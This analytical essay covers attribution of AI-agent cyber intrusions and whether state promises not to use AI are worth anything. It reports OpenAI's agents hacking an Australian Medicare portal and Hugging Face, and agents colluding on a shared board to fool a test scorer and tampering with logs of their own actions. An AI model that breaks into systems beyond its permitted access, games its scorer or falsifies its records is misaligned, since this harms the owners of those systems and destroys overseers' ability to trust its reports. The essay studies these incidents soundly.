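OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Australia four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the message at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

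Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he had just spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

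An inquiry was to examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. The failure was partly excusable, because the agent took nothing very sensitive from a public website, and OpenAI found no sign that it had deleted anything or left itself a way back in. But the agent did create a small test file on the server and read it back. An intruder preparing for sabotage might begin the same way, and Australia would presumably have missed that too.

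### Whether it was a hack

Albanese said the agent had "infiltrated" the portal and gained unauthorised access to non-public files. His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the files to something behind a not particularly high fence, which the agent had climbed without anyone asking it to.

On 25 September, Martin (2026) questioned in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* whether the portal had restricted access. Archived copies of the site indicated that it had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also a guest entry point that let anyone in without a password. The site's code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to that entry point.

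The archived code also suggested innocent explanations for other parts of the government's account. Albanese had mentioned internal file names, which the site may have published in the same code. He had also said the agent wrote files to the server, but the portal had long created a temporary image whenever someone asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

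OpenAI's email of 10 September, later made public, supports the government. In it, OpenAI said that the model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" through the public interface, without an account or password, and had read parts of internal program files and settings. An open guest entry point would explain why the agent needed no password, but not obviously how it read the server's internal files. The wording leaves some room for doubt, because a reporting website carries out an instruction of a sort every time it draws a chart. But OpenAI called the problem a security vulnerability, and Services Australia's testers confirmed it. Most likely, the agent entered through an open guest entry point and then made the server do something its designers had not intended, which most people would call a minor hack.

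On 28 September, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologised. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then called the company constructive and open. A week later, OpenAI's strategy chief admitted to Australian lawmakers that the company had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). These admissions are good evidence but not conclusive. OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with a country that looks attractive for AI data centres, so it had a reason to apologise even if the government was exaggerating.

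The agent's activity logs would probably settle the dispute, because they should contain the exact instructions it sent. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when doubts about the hack surfaced in September. Unlike in the usual attribution dispute, everyone agreed that the agent was an AI and whose it was, because the developer had said so, but they disagreed about whether it had broken in. An assuring state accused on the same evidence could quote a former head of Britain's cyber security agency in its defence.

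### Tracing agents from public records

Researchers without access to OpenAI's logs linked some of its agents to other attempted break-ins. The agents had often sent web addresses to urlquery.net, a security service that opens a link in a browser and publishes a report on what happened. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, found tens of thousands of requests in those reports that appeared to come from AI agents, some from as early as March 2026.

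Most of the agents seemed to be looking up facts. In three cases, when ordinary requests failed, agents tried standard hacking techniques against the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers found no evidence that any attempt succeeded but could not rule it out, because agents could also have used private scans or other services.

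To work out whose agents these were, the researchers compared them with agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Those agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports. The attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute matched the wiki activity in their targets, methods and timing, so the researchers linked both directly to OpenAI. They did not do so for the New Mexico attempt.

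This kind of matching can show that one operator was probably behind two sets of activity, but it cannot identify the operator. In this case, OpenAI had already done so. If the company had said nothing about the wiki, the researchers could have described the group in detail without knowing whose it was.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. One was a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", but anyone could add such a tag, so it is weak evidence of who sent them. The content of the requests was more informative, because nearly all the tagged ones fitted a question from a public test of AI web research, about which of four states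 had the most school counsellors relative to victims of race-related bullying. Someone was probably training or testing the agents on that question.

The researchers were more cautious about Canada's national archives, where agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 13 requests containing attack code. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents and the dates were close, but they declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence. That seems right, since other companies' agents might well behave the same way.

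A hostile state would be harder to trace this way. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the activity was visible because the agents had to improvise with public internet services, whereas attackers who build their own infrastructure leave fewer such traces. Public records had gaps even for these agents, which were not trying to spy on anyone. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026), a 48-hour investigation of the same activity, found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. Public information alone was not enough to rule out access to sensitive data.

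### Telling an accident from an order

Suppose the Medicare portal had belonged to a restraining state and OpenAI had been based in an assuring state. The assuring state's government could reply that the intrusion was an accident, that a private company was responsible, and that no official had wanted the data. As far as anyone knows, all of that is true of the Australian case, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same.

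The public evidence favours an accident. The agents that Transluce studied looked for both Thai drug-enforcement statistics and American school data, and an intelligence service is unlikely to have wanted both. OpenAI's email to Services Australia also suggests an accident, because spies rarely tell their victims how they got in. A government that expected exposure might have a company confess to an accident first, but it would have had little reason to do so over a statistics website.

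Frequent accidents would make good cover for a deliberate operation, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assuring state's companies cause 20 accidental intrusions abroad for every one that its government orders. If a restraining state discovers an intrusion by one of those companies' agents and knows nothing else about it, the chance that it was deliberate is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent, so the state would be right to accept the excuse almost every time. The target could change these odds considerably, because an intrusion into an air defence network would be harder to explain as a research agent's mistake than one into a health website.

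As with the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, the victim's records may not show the purpose of a breach. Albanese assumed the agent's interest in spending on medicines was commercial. OpenAI later said that the breach had occurred during training. Either explanation is consistent with an agent collecting figures on medical spending, but so is an order from an intelligence service that wanted to test the government's defences.

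The developer's logs can include an agent's task and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, and the Hugging Face case shows how much these can add. OpenAI let two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, study about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their reasoning. Redwood Research reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. According to the reviewers' explanation in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were taking a hacking test and had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers.

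Nobody could have got that explanation from Hugging Face's 17,000 events alone, because the same commands would have appeared there if a military hacker had wanted the company's source code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on the day of OpenAI's admission, weeks before the outside review came out. That was reasonable to believe of another AI company that had just confessed, but a restraining state would be unwise to extend the same trust to a rival government.

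Testing the claim about a private company would also require logs. A record of who started the task, on whose account and under which contract, could help show whether the state had instructed or controlled the company. A record of where the agent sent the data could also help show this.

But a developer decides what outsiders see. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with how little OpenAI had published. OpenAI's full report, published four weeks later, was 37 pages long but left out the prompt, the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. This omission matters little if everyone accepts that the attack was an accident, but the prompt would be the most important document in a dispute over whether someone had ordered it.

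The outside review also had limits. METR (2026) states that OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and that the company's own investigation was out of scope. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of AI models for its experiments. Some agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer, so a developer could hand over everything it had and still give investigators a false record.

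An innocent assuring state might still refuse to show its logs, because they could reveal how its most advanced models work, what its companies test them on, and which flaws they have found in other people's software. A refusal would therefore prove little, and the restraining state could neither confirm its accusation nor drop it.

If the assuring state handed over its logs, a victim with good records could partly check them, as with the archive from the Taiwan attack. Hugging Face could look for each of its 17,000 events in OpenAI's transcripts, and an event with no counterpart would mean something was missing or altered. Australia would have found this harder, since its officials had needed OpenAI to tell them what the agent had done. Even if every event matched, the records would show only what the agents did and what people had told them in writing. If an intelligence officer had visited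 the company and asked it to add a country's websites to the next round of tests, the visit would not appear in either set of records.

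## How the cases compare and what wider records show

The times in this table run from the start of each operation unless it gives another starting point.

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed first | Time until someone named a culprit | Main evidence | Did the culprit admit it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 3 years | A security firm in Belarus, unless Iran already knew | About 5 years | Code, inspectors' counts, press reports | No | Iran played down the damage |
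| Olympic Destroyer | At once, when it struck | The Games' staff | 2 weeks unofficially, 32 months officially | Code, reused infrastructure, intelligence | No | Charges against six officers |
| Chinese hacking after the 2015 promise | Varied | Security firms and US intelligence | 2½ years after the promise | Counts of intrusions, intelligence | No | Tariffs (partly for other reasons), charges |
| Albania | 14 months | Government staff, when the attackers struck | 8 weeks after the attack | Reused code, a pattern of email thefts | No, though a front group claimed it | Albania cut ties, US sanctions, more attacks |
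| China's time centre | Unclear | Unclear | About 3 years | Similar tools, login times | No | No known support from other governments |
| Pentagon vaccine campaign | Months | Facebook's staff | About 4 years | Officials' accounts, platform data | Partly | A Senate inquiry in Manila |
| Claude Code campaign | Unclear | Anthropic | About 2 months after discovery | Activity logs, infrastructure | No | Closed accounts, warnings to victims |
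| Taiwan | Under 3 weeks | Taiwan's monitoring units | Nobody has officially named one | The agents' own files | No | Warnings and repairs |
| Hugging Face | Days | Hugging Face | About 10 days after the peak | OpenAI's records, matching passwords | Yes | An outside review |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | OpenAI | 12 weeks privately, 14 publicly | OpenAI's records | Yes | An apology and an inquiry |

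Victims were the first to notice four of these operations. Two of the four hardly count as detection, because the attackers in Pyeongchang and Albania made their presence obvious by wrecking computers. Only Taiwan and Hugging Face caught intruders that had not revealed themselves, and both faced AI agents that did a great deal in a few days, which is easier to spot than patient spying.

Outsiders found Stuxnet, the Pentagon's accounts and the Claude Code campaign, while OpenAI found its own agent's visit to Medicare. The claim that discovery usually comes from outsiders or the operator's own mistakes is therefore only about half right, though it fits the quieter operations better. Among the cases in the table, a mistake led directly to discovery only with Stuxnet, which spread too far. A mistake also exposed the Russian-speaking hackers, who are not in the table, when they left a server open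 to Google. Mistakes helped more with identifying the culprit, as when the Olympic attackers reused web addresses.

Admissions settled who was responsible more quickly and completely than forensic work did. Hardly anyone doubts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or that the Pentagon ran a campaign against Chinese vaccines. Forensic work was better at establishing what had happened and at clearing those wrongly suspected, as Kaspersky did for North Korea. But the admissions left gaps. OpenAI's did not end the argument over whether its agent had hacked Medicare, and the Pentagon denied responsibility for the best-known posts.

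The larger problem is that the only culprits who confessed had fairly little to lose. OpenAI's breaches were accidents, and the Pentagon wrote to the Philippine government after Reuters had published the story. No government in the table has officially admitted breaking into another state's computers. The only attackers who claimed responsibility, in the Albanian case, did so under a false identity.

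### How long intruders go unnoticed

Ten cases that drew international attention are a poor sample, so it helps to compare them with larger records. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes widely used figures on dwell time. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders hide on equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor, averaged 393 days. Albania's 14 months was therefore long, but not extraordinary for intruders who are trying to stay.

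The overall median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, so it has fallen by about 90% in a decade. Better defences probably explain some of this. But ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they lock a victim's files and demand payment, so a larger share of ransomware cases would lower the median even if nobody got better at catching spies.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases. An outsider told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers did in 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, the attackers told them 44 per cent of the time. Mandiant does not give a separate breakdown for espionage, the one a restraining state would most want.

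The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a database of politically significant incidents led by Heidelberg University, is a rough substitute. One of its categories covers intruders who gained control of a system but did nothing further that anyone could see. They may have been spying or preparing for later sabotage. Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues (2024), in *2023 Cyber Activity Balance*, report that security companies disclosed 60 per cent of these operations, compared with 24 per cent of all operations recorded that year. Disclosure came an average of 12.8 months after the intruders got in, whereas disruptive attacks became public in about two months. These figures support the idea that outsiders matter most for quiet operations, but they don't quite prove it, because a victim may notice an intruder and then hire the company that announces it.

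Evidence can also be lost during a long dwell time. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that organisations commonly keep their network records for only 90 days. The median dwell time in espionage cases is 122 days, so at least half of the victims who keep records for 90 days will have deleted the record of the break-in before they discover the intrusion. They might still prove that someone was there, but they would find it harder to show how the intruder got in, and from where.

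Even the known durations are probably too short. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 public reports, most of them by security companies, from 2014 to 2023 on covert, long-running hacking campaigns. The campaigns lasted 137 days on average and ranged from one day to nearly five years. But the researchers had to count from the earliest known activity because the true start was often unknown.

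### How often someone names a culprit

EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* reports 4,817 recorded incidents as of early October 2026. The most recent overall attribution rate appears to be for 2023, when 65 per cent of 895 newly recorded operations had at least one public attribution, according to Bund and colleagues.

The attackers themselves, mainly ransomware gangs and political activists, made 45 per cent of the attributions by claiming responsibility. Security companies and researchers made 35 per cent, and the victims' governments 12 per cent. Everyone else besides the attackers made at most 379 attributions in total, so at most 42 per cent of the operations had a culprit named by someone other than the attacker. The 80 attributions by victims' governments could cover at most 9 per cent of the operations.

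Many attributions also name a group but no country. Besides the 35 per cent of operations with no attribution, 26 per cent had a named attacker but no known country of origin. Only about 39 per cent had even a suspected country, and that alone does not establish the third element of proof, that the attackers acted for a state.

Public attribution took ten months on average. Attackers claimed their own work in little more than one month, security companies took almost 11, and victims' governments took about two months longer than the companies. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, but some take 50 months or more. According to the tracker, the vast majority of incidents are eventually attributed, which seems inconsistent with the 65 per cent figure unless many of the missing attributions came later.

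Attribution has become faster since 2020, but *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*, by Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, explains this partly by gangs and activists advertising their attacks. Governments can still take years to accuse another government. Russian military intelligence broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020 and took thousands of confidential documents. Estonia named the unit responsible in September 2024, the first time it had formally blamed a foreign state for a cyber operation. The 32 months that governments took to attribute Olympic Destroyer look fairly normal by comparison.

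The cases in the table are less typical in the responses they drew. Only 12 per cent of the operations recorded in 2023 drew any political response, and just two led to economic sanctions. The quick support Albania received from Washington and London was also unusual. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) found that countries did not jointly attribute any specific incident against a European Union member in 2025, though they made five joint attributions for incidents elsewhere. It also describes a rise in unattributed incidents. When hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for several hours in April 2025, European states issued no specific statement of solidarity, and Norway responded alone.

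False flags like the one in Pyeongchang seem rare. Only five of the incidents that EuRepoC added in 2023 had disputed attributions or information, and one of those was an alleged Ukrainian operation posing as Russia's Wagner group. But a false flag that worked would appear in the database under the wrong country's name, with no dispute recorded.

### What security companies choose to publish

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell security, and their free reports are also advertisements. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested how this affects what the companies report. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They expected companies to favour cases with clever methods, rich or prominent victims, and attackers already notorious among their customers. They therefore expected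 companies to neglect campaign groups, journalists and dissidents, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13 per cent, discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. These figures are consistent with bias, but hackers might also attack civil society groups less often. There is better evidence of bias in the reports on one Russian group, APT28. When researchers at Citizen Lab, a university research centre, examined one of APT28's email campaigns, civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets, almost as many as governments at 24 per cent. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

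The companies also blamed a narrower set of countries. They attributed 35 of 40 campaigns against civil society to China, Russia or Iran, whereas the independent centres attributed only six of 17 to those three. The centres' other attributions included Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, none of which the companies named. The study acknowledges that the centres are also biased, because they look for attacks on civil society. (Deibert directs Citizen Lab.) The comparison therefore shows that the companies' reporting is incomplete, but not what a complete list would contain.

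The study did not measure how often companies report operations by Western governments, but other records suggest that they seldom do. In EuRepoC's figures for 2023, state or state-linked groups from North Korea account for 41 operations, China for 38, Iran for 34 and Russia for 32. The United States accounts for five, four of which were FBI operations to disrupt criminal and foreign state hackers. BISI's *APTs Global Review 2022–2025* puts North America at 2.6 per cent of recorded activity by state-linked hacking groups, against 16.4 per cent for Europe.

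The BBC's *Why is it so rare to hear about Western cyber-attacks?* cites two rankings that place the United States first in the world in cyber power, so lack of ability cannot explain why so few Western attacks are reported. The article gives several other explanations from people in the industry. Western security companies have few customers in rival countries, so they do not see the networks that Western agencies attack. Many also earn money from government contracts. Steve Stone, a former intelligence worker who now runs a research team at a security company, thought it likely that some companies hold back what they know about Western attacks, though he had never been on a team that did. Another researcher thought Western operations were more precise and less conspicuous.

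All of these could be true at once, and no one has measured how much each contributes. The United States might also carry out fewer operations than its rivals, though Snowden's revelations make it hard to believe that the difference is close to eight to one.

### When the suspect is home to the investigators

These biases would matter greatly to a restraining state if the assuring state were the United States. American companies made 59 of the attributions that EuRepoC recorded from security companies in 2023, followed by Russian companies with eight and Israeli and Slovak companies with seven each. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* describes Kaspersky as the exception among mostly Western publishers because it has exposed Western operations that few others reported. The paper adds that Chinese companies have begun to name attackers too.

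Raw counts could badly mislead such a state. If, to use invented figures, public reports exposed one in five Chinese operations and one in fifty American ones, and each country carried out 50, the public record would contain ten Chinese operations and one American. A government relying on those counts would wrongly conclude that China had carried out ten times as many operations as the United States.

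The assuring state's security vendors might be better able to see an attack on the restraining state than one on China or Russia. If the restraining state is on good terms with the assuring state, its ministries and companies probably already use those vendors' products. But the vendors might still be reluctant to publish what they see, and a poor restraining state, like the civil society groups in the study, might not be a very valuable customer.

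Governments may not fill the gap. The German research institute SWP (2021) examined five major incidents and found that attribution in the European Union was slow and relied on intelligence from NATO partners. If states as wealthy as Germany and France need such help, most restraining states would too.

### What records of discovered attacks leave out

All of these records begin with an incident that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many operations remain undiscovered. This limits even figures that seem to measure detection, such as Mandiant's median, which leaves out an intruder who has been inside a ministry for six years and is still undetected. Finding that intruder would tend to raise the median, even though detection had improved. The increase from 11 to 14 days could therefore mean that spies are hiding better or that defenders are catching more of the ones who hide well.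 Mandiant links it to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases it investigated, which fits either explanation.

The records also cover some kinds of breach much better than others. Mandiant and EuRepoC mainly count intrusions into computers, so neither would help much in estimating how often campaigns like the Pentagon's go unnoticed. They also contain little about AI agents so far. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and the attacks on Taiwan and Hugging Face came the following summer. Dwell times from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to intruders that can finish in four days.

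A restraining state would most like to know its chance of identifying the country behind a breach. EuRepoC's 39 per cent covers only operations that someone has already found, so it does not measure that chance. If victims or outsiders discover half of all quiet operations and identify a suspected country for 39 per cent of those, the overall chance is about 20 per cent. If they discover a tenth, it is about 4 per cent. The public record does not show which of these discovery rates is closer to the truth.

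## What an assurance is worth when a breach may never be proved

A government thinking of breaking its promise does not need to be sure that it will escape. It only has to judge that the gain is worth the risk. A breach pays when

G > q × P,

where G is the gain, q is the chance that someone proves the breach, and P is the penalty that follows. A promise could therefore hold even if nobody would ever prove most breaches, provided that the penalty was large enough.

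Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that someone would notice an attack, a 0.5 probability that investigators would then trace it to the assuring state, and a 0.5 probability that they would then show AI use. Multiplying these gives a q of 0.15, so the penalty would have to be about 6.7 times the gain. Better monitoring would help somewhat, but even if it raised the probability of noticing to 0.9, the penalty would still have to be about 4.4 times the gain.

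Slow proof increases the required penalty. Governments took 32 months to accuse Russia officially over Olympic Destroyer. Suppose an assuring state carries out five operations before anyone can prove the first, each with an independent 0.15 chance of being proved. The chance that investigators eventually prove at least one is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. If the penalty is the same however many operations there were, it must be about nine times the gain from each one.

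Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to keep its promise. If other governments would penalise a state that had kept its promise 3 per cent of the time, a breach would raise its risk of being penalised by only 12 percentage points, to 15 per cent. To deter the breach, the penalty would have to be 8.3 times what the state gained from it.

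### What a quiet year shows

The restraining state has a different problem. It sees blackouts, leaks and equipment failures, and has to decide how far to trust the promise. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that the assuring state is cheating. In any year, the chance of a suspicious incident is 60 per cent if the assuring state is cheating and 20 per cent if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after an incident should be

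(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14 per cent,

and after a quiet year it should be

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 2.6 per cent.

An incident nearly triples the probability that the assuring state has broken its promise, but the state is still about six times as likely to have kept it as to have broken it. A year without an incident roughly halves the probability of a breach.

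If every year were a separate test of this kind, ten quiet years in a row would reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 19,000. This result depends on the assumption that cheating causes more incidents. If breaches leave no more trace than ordinary events do, the chance of an incident is 20 per cent with or without cheating, and the suspicion stays at 5 per cent however many quiet years pass.

A restraining state would not know which of these situations it was in. If it thought a cheat was equally likely to use noisy or untraceable methods, ten quiet years would lower its suspicion to about 2.6 per cent. More quiet years would hardly lower it further, because they are evidence only against noisy methods. Untraceable methods are a practical concern, since the sabotage program fast16 dates from 2005 and nobody publicly explained it until 2026.

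### Putting a value on the promise

The promise can be valuable without removing all suspicion. Its value to the restraining state is

V = (p₀ − p₁) × H,

where p₀ is the chance of a serious AI attack without the promise, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the harm such an attack would do. If the promise cut the chance over a decade from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, and an attack would do $400 billion of damage, the promise would be worth $12 billion.

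This is the value of the promise to a state that has already given up advanced AI. A state that is still deciding must compare the whole bargain with keeping its own AI programme. If keeping its own systems for defence would leave only a 6 per cent chance of an attack, the bargain would raise that risk by one percentage point. On these figures, the added risk would cost the state $4 billion, which it would have to weigh against the savings from staying out of the race.

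In practice nobody can measure p₁ directly, so any estimate has to rest on an argument about what would stop the assuring state from attacking. The most obvious restraint is fear of retaliation.

### How attackers hide behind one another

The chance that a victim retaliates against the right state depends partly on who else might attack. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model one defender facing several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees either nothing unusual or some evidence about who attacked, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

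Retaliating against a guilty state gives the defender a benefit of y. Retaliating against an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. The defender therefore retaliates when its belief that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker strikes when its gain, as a fraction of the harm retaliation would do, exceeds the increase in its chance of retaliation from striking.

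When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more after any given attack and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too. An assuring state could benefit in this way from the spread of AI agents, because the more criminals and rival governments use them, the less likely it is that any particular AI attack came from the assuring state.

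Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors: false alarms, failures to detect an attack, and blaming the wrong attacker. In their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender correctly identifies who carried out the newly detected ones, or if it identifies attackers as accurately as before. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot attribute to the attacker, because the ambiguous attack makes its evidence about everyone else less clear.

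Better detection can therefore backfire. In one of their examples, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi ones. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough about apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes Iran less sure that apparent Israeli attacks are Israeli, and it stops retaliating altogether. Both countries then attack at every opportunity.

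Conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks if it is found only occasionally. In another example, the United States retaliates for two-thirds of the attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they don't find it, they think a false alarm is more likely than they did before, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities.

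Activity logs could have the same effect on a non-use assurance. If a restraining state once used the assuring state's own logs to prove a breach, its allies might doubt any later accusation that came without logs.

In the model, giving a victim a harsher way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender may choose the mild option when it would otherwise have used the harsh one. A restraining state that could either expel some diplomats or resume its AI programme would probably expel the diplomats. The model leaves out some dangers of harsher options, though. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that it cannot show what might follow if threats of nuclear retaliation became normal.

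If a defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, it does better and every attacker attacks less often. Even so, the best policy may call for less retaliation after especially ambiguous evidence, partly because successful deterrence makes such evidence more likely to be a false alarm. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, similarly advises governments to respond firmly when they have the right information and to accept that they cannot deter or answer every attack.

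A further result is that the most attractive states to imitate in a false flag are those that are already aggressive and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. This should worry an honest assuring state, because distinctive traces from its AI would make it more tempting to frame as well as easier to catch in a breach.

### Punishing without proof

A promise between states lasts for years, so the restraining state could respond to incidents as they build up instead of waiting to prove one of them. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a similar problem in 1984. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep the price high, but they cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats and also when demand is weak.

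In the model, whenever the price drops below a certain level, the firms all compete freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. If they have set the level and the period well, nobody cheats, so every price war begins because of weak demand, and every firm knows that the others have not cheated. They have to fight the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

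A restraining state could announce a similar rule: it would resume AI development for two years after any suspicious incident, whether or not it could prove a breach. With the earlier figures of 60 and 20 per cent, cheating would raise the yearly chance of triggering the rule by 40 percentage points. To deter cheating, the assuring state's loss from the suspension would then need to be only 2.5 times its gain from a year of cheating, compared with 6.7 times if the restraining state insisted on proof and had a 0.15 chance of obtaining it.

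However, an honest assuring state would trigger the rule one year in five. If the rule required an incident in each of two consecutive years, an honest state would have a 4 per cent chance of triggering it in any such pair of years. But a cheat would have only a 36 per cent chance, and it would have collected two years of gains, so its loss from the suspension would have to be 6.25 times a year's gain.

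The comparison with a cartel is also too favourable in two ways. A firm can increase production quickly, but a state that has closed its AI laboratories might achieve very little in two years. Anyone who wanted to wreck the bargain would also no longer need a convincing forgery, because causing a suspicious blackout would be enough.

### When a victim should stay silent

A threat to retaliate also deters only if the retaliation would hurt the attacker. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models an attacker that may or may not be vulnerable to blame, and a victim that may or may not know whether it is. An attacker is vulnerable if, for example, the victim could strike back or exposure would damage the attacker politically. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it and benefits the victim, but blaming an invulnerable one only hurts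 the victim, perhaps by making the victim look weak.

A victim that is unsure should blame the attacker when it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is greater than

v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C).

Here C is the cost of blaming an invulnerable attacker, n is the cost of doing nothing, and g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable one. If C is 10, n is 2 and g is 6, the victim should be more than 50 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming it. If public anger raised the cost of doing nothing to 6, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

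A victim that knows who attacked it may still be right to say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. After Japan detained a fishing-boat captain, it did not directly accuse China of halting exports of rare earths, which Japan's electronics industry needed, to force his release. Edwards and colleagues think that Syria probably knew who was responsible, and that both victims would have looked weak if they had accused someone and then done nothing.

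Other states considering a similar bargain might take the lack of accusations against an assuring state as a good sign, even if its existing partners had noticed breaches and kept quiet because they thought complaining would only make things worse.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its ability to attribute attacks, and that the only effective deterrents are to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss. That seems slightly too strong, even in their own model. A vulnerable attacker facing an unsure victim holds back if

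k > G ÷ l,

where k is the chance it gives to the victim knowing enough to blame it effectively, G is its gain and l is the loss it would suffer. This is close to the inequality that began this discussion, with k in place of q. An attacker that stands to lose five times what it would gain needs to think the chance is only a little over 20 per cent. Better attribution can therefore deter it, as long as it knows about the improvement. But an invulnerable attacker always attacks in the model, however good the victim's evidence is.

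### When reputation stops mattering

A state with a large enough lead in AI might become invulnerable. Patell and Guest consider the extreme case, in which the United States gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They are unsure whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. If the United States did gain one, they doubt that concern for its reputation would be enough to make it keep a promise not to threaten other states' survival.

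American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state would need those dealings much less. A rival also cannot rely on the good intentions of today's officials, because they may leave office, or may change their minds once they have far more power than anyone has had before.

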